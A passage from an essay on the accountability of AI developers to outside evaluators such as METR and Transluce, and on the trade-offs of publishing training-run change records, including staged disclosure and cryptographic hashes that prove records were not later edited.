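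The objection about authority concerns what counts as accountability. METR can ask questions and pass judgement in public, so Anthropic faces some consequences if the judgement is bad. But METR can't stop a release or fine anyone. By Bovens's standard, it is a real forum with weak sanctions, and its position depends on the company it judges. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. The working arrangements are similar, but bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them.

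OpenAI's arrangement has a similar weakness. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a stronger forum than the public because it sees the full findings and can question executives. Many researchers are still disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports their view that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

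Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get any information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. These proposals focus on how companies use AI internally, but they would also suit an investigation of a training run.

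### The dispute over disclosure

The best argument for publishing a full record is that it lets outsiders trace the causes of a model's problems. Readers of Marin's account can learn why its 32-billion-parameter model did badly at school mathematics before Marin repeated the last stage of training, and they can dispute the explanation. If a closed model has an odd weakness, outsiders can only guess whether it comes from leaked data, a late change to the data mixture or a fault that someone decided to tolerate. Cooper and colleagues consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for identifying who is responsible for a harm.

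Disclosure also helps other developers. Marin got the idea of adding QK-Norm from other teams' reports, and it might have abandoned its run without those reports.

The argument against publication rests on the same fact, that a complete change record lists the remedies that failed as well as the one that worked. Failures are expensive to discover, and a competitor with the OPT-175B logbook, for example, could avoid many of Meta's false starts. A company that sells access to its models would in effect pay for a rival's experiments by publishing such a record while it is new. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is partly about safety, if one believes slower progress is safer, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two motivates a particular redaction.

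Engineers may also write less frankly if they expect strangers to read their notes. Marin's records are evidence against this, since they were public from the start and still include jokes about necromancy and an admission that the team guessed some settings. But Marin is an open laboratory with little to lose if its work looks improvised. An employee of a large company has to consider that a lawyer might read "we guessed the learning rate" aloud in court. If engineers respond by discussing changes only in conversation, the company loses the record too, and the next team on the project can't learn from it. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle publication, redaction and court-ordered disclosure, which would at least let engineers know who might read their notes.

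Giving different readers different parts of the record at different times would resolve much of the conflict. The company could keep everything, let evaluators read it all, and publish a short list of the consequential changes without their exact settings. It could publish the rest later. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing needed for a given result falls about ninefold in two years, so many of the secrets in a two-year-old training log will have lost most of their value. The causes of the model's faults would still matter if people were still using it.

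Delay gives a company time to rewrite its records. To guard against this, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of each change record on the day of the decision. The hash is a short number computed from the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents if the file includes some random text. An evaluator or court that later receives the record can recompute the hash, which will differ if even one letter has changed. A match proves that the file hasn't been edited since the hash was published, but not that the engineer wrote down the real reason or that the company recorded every change.
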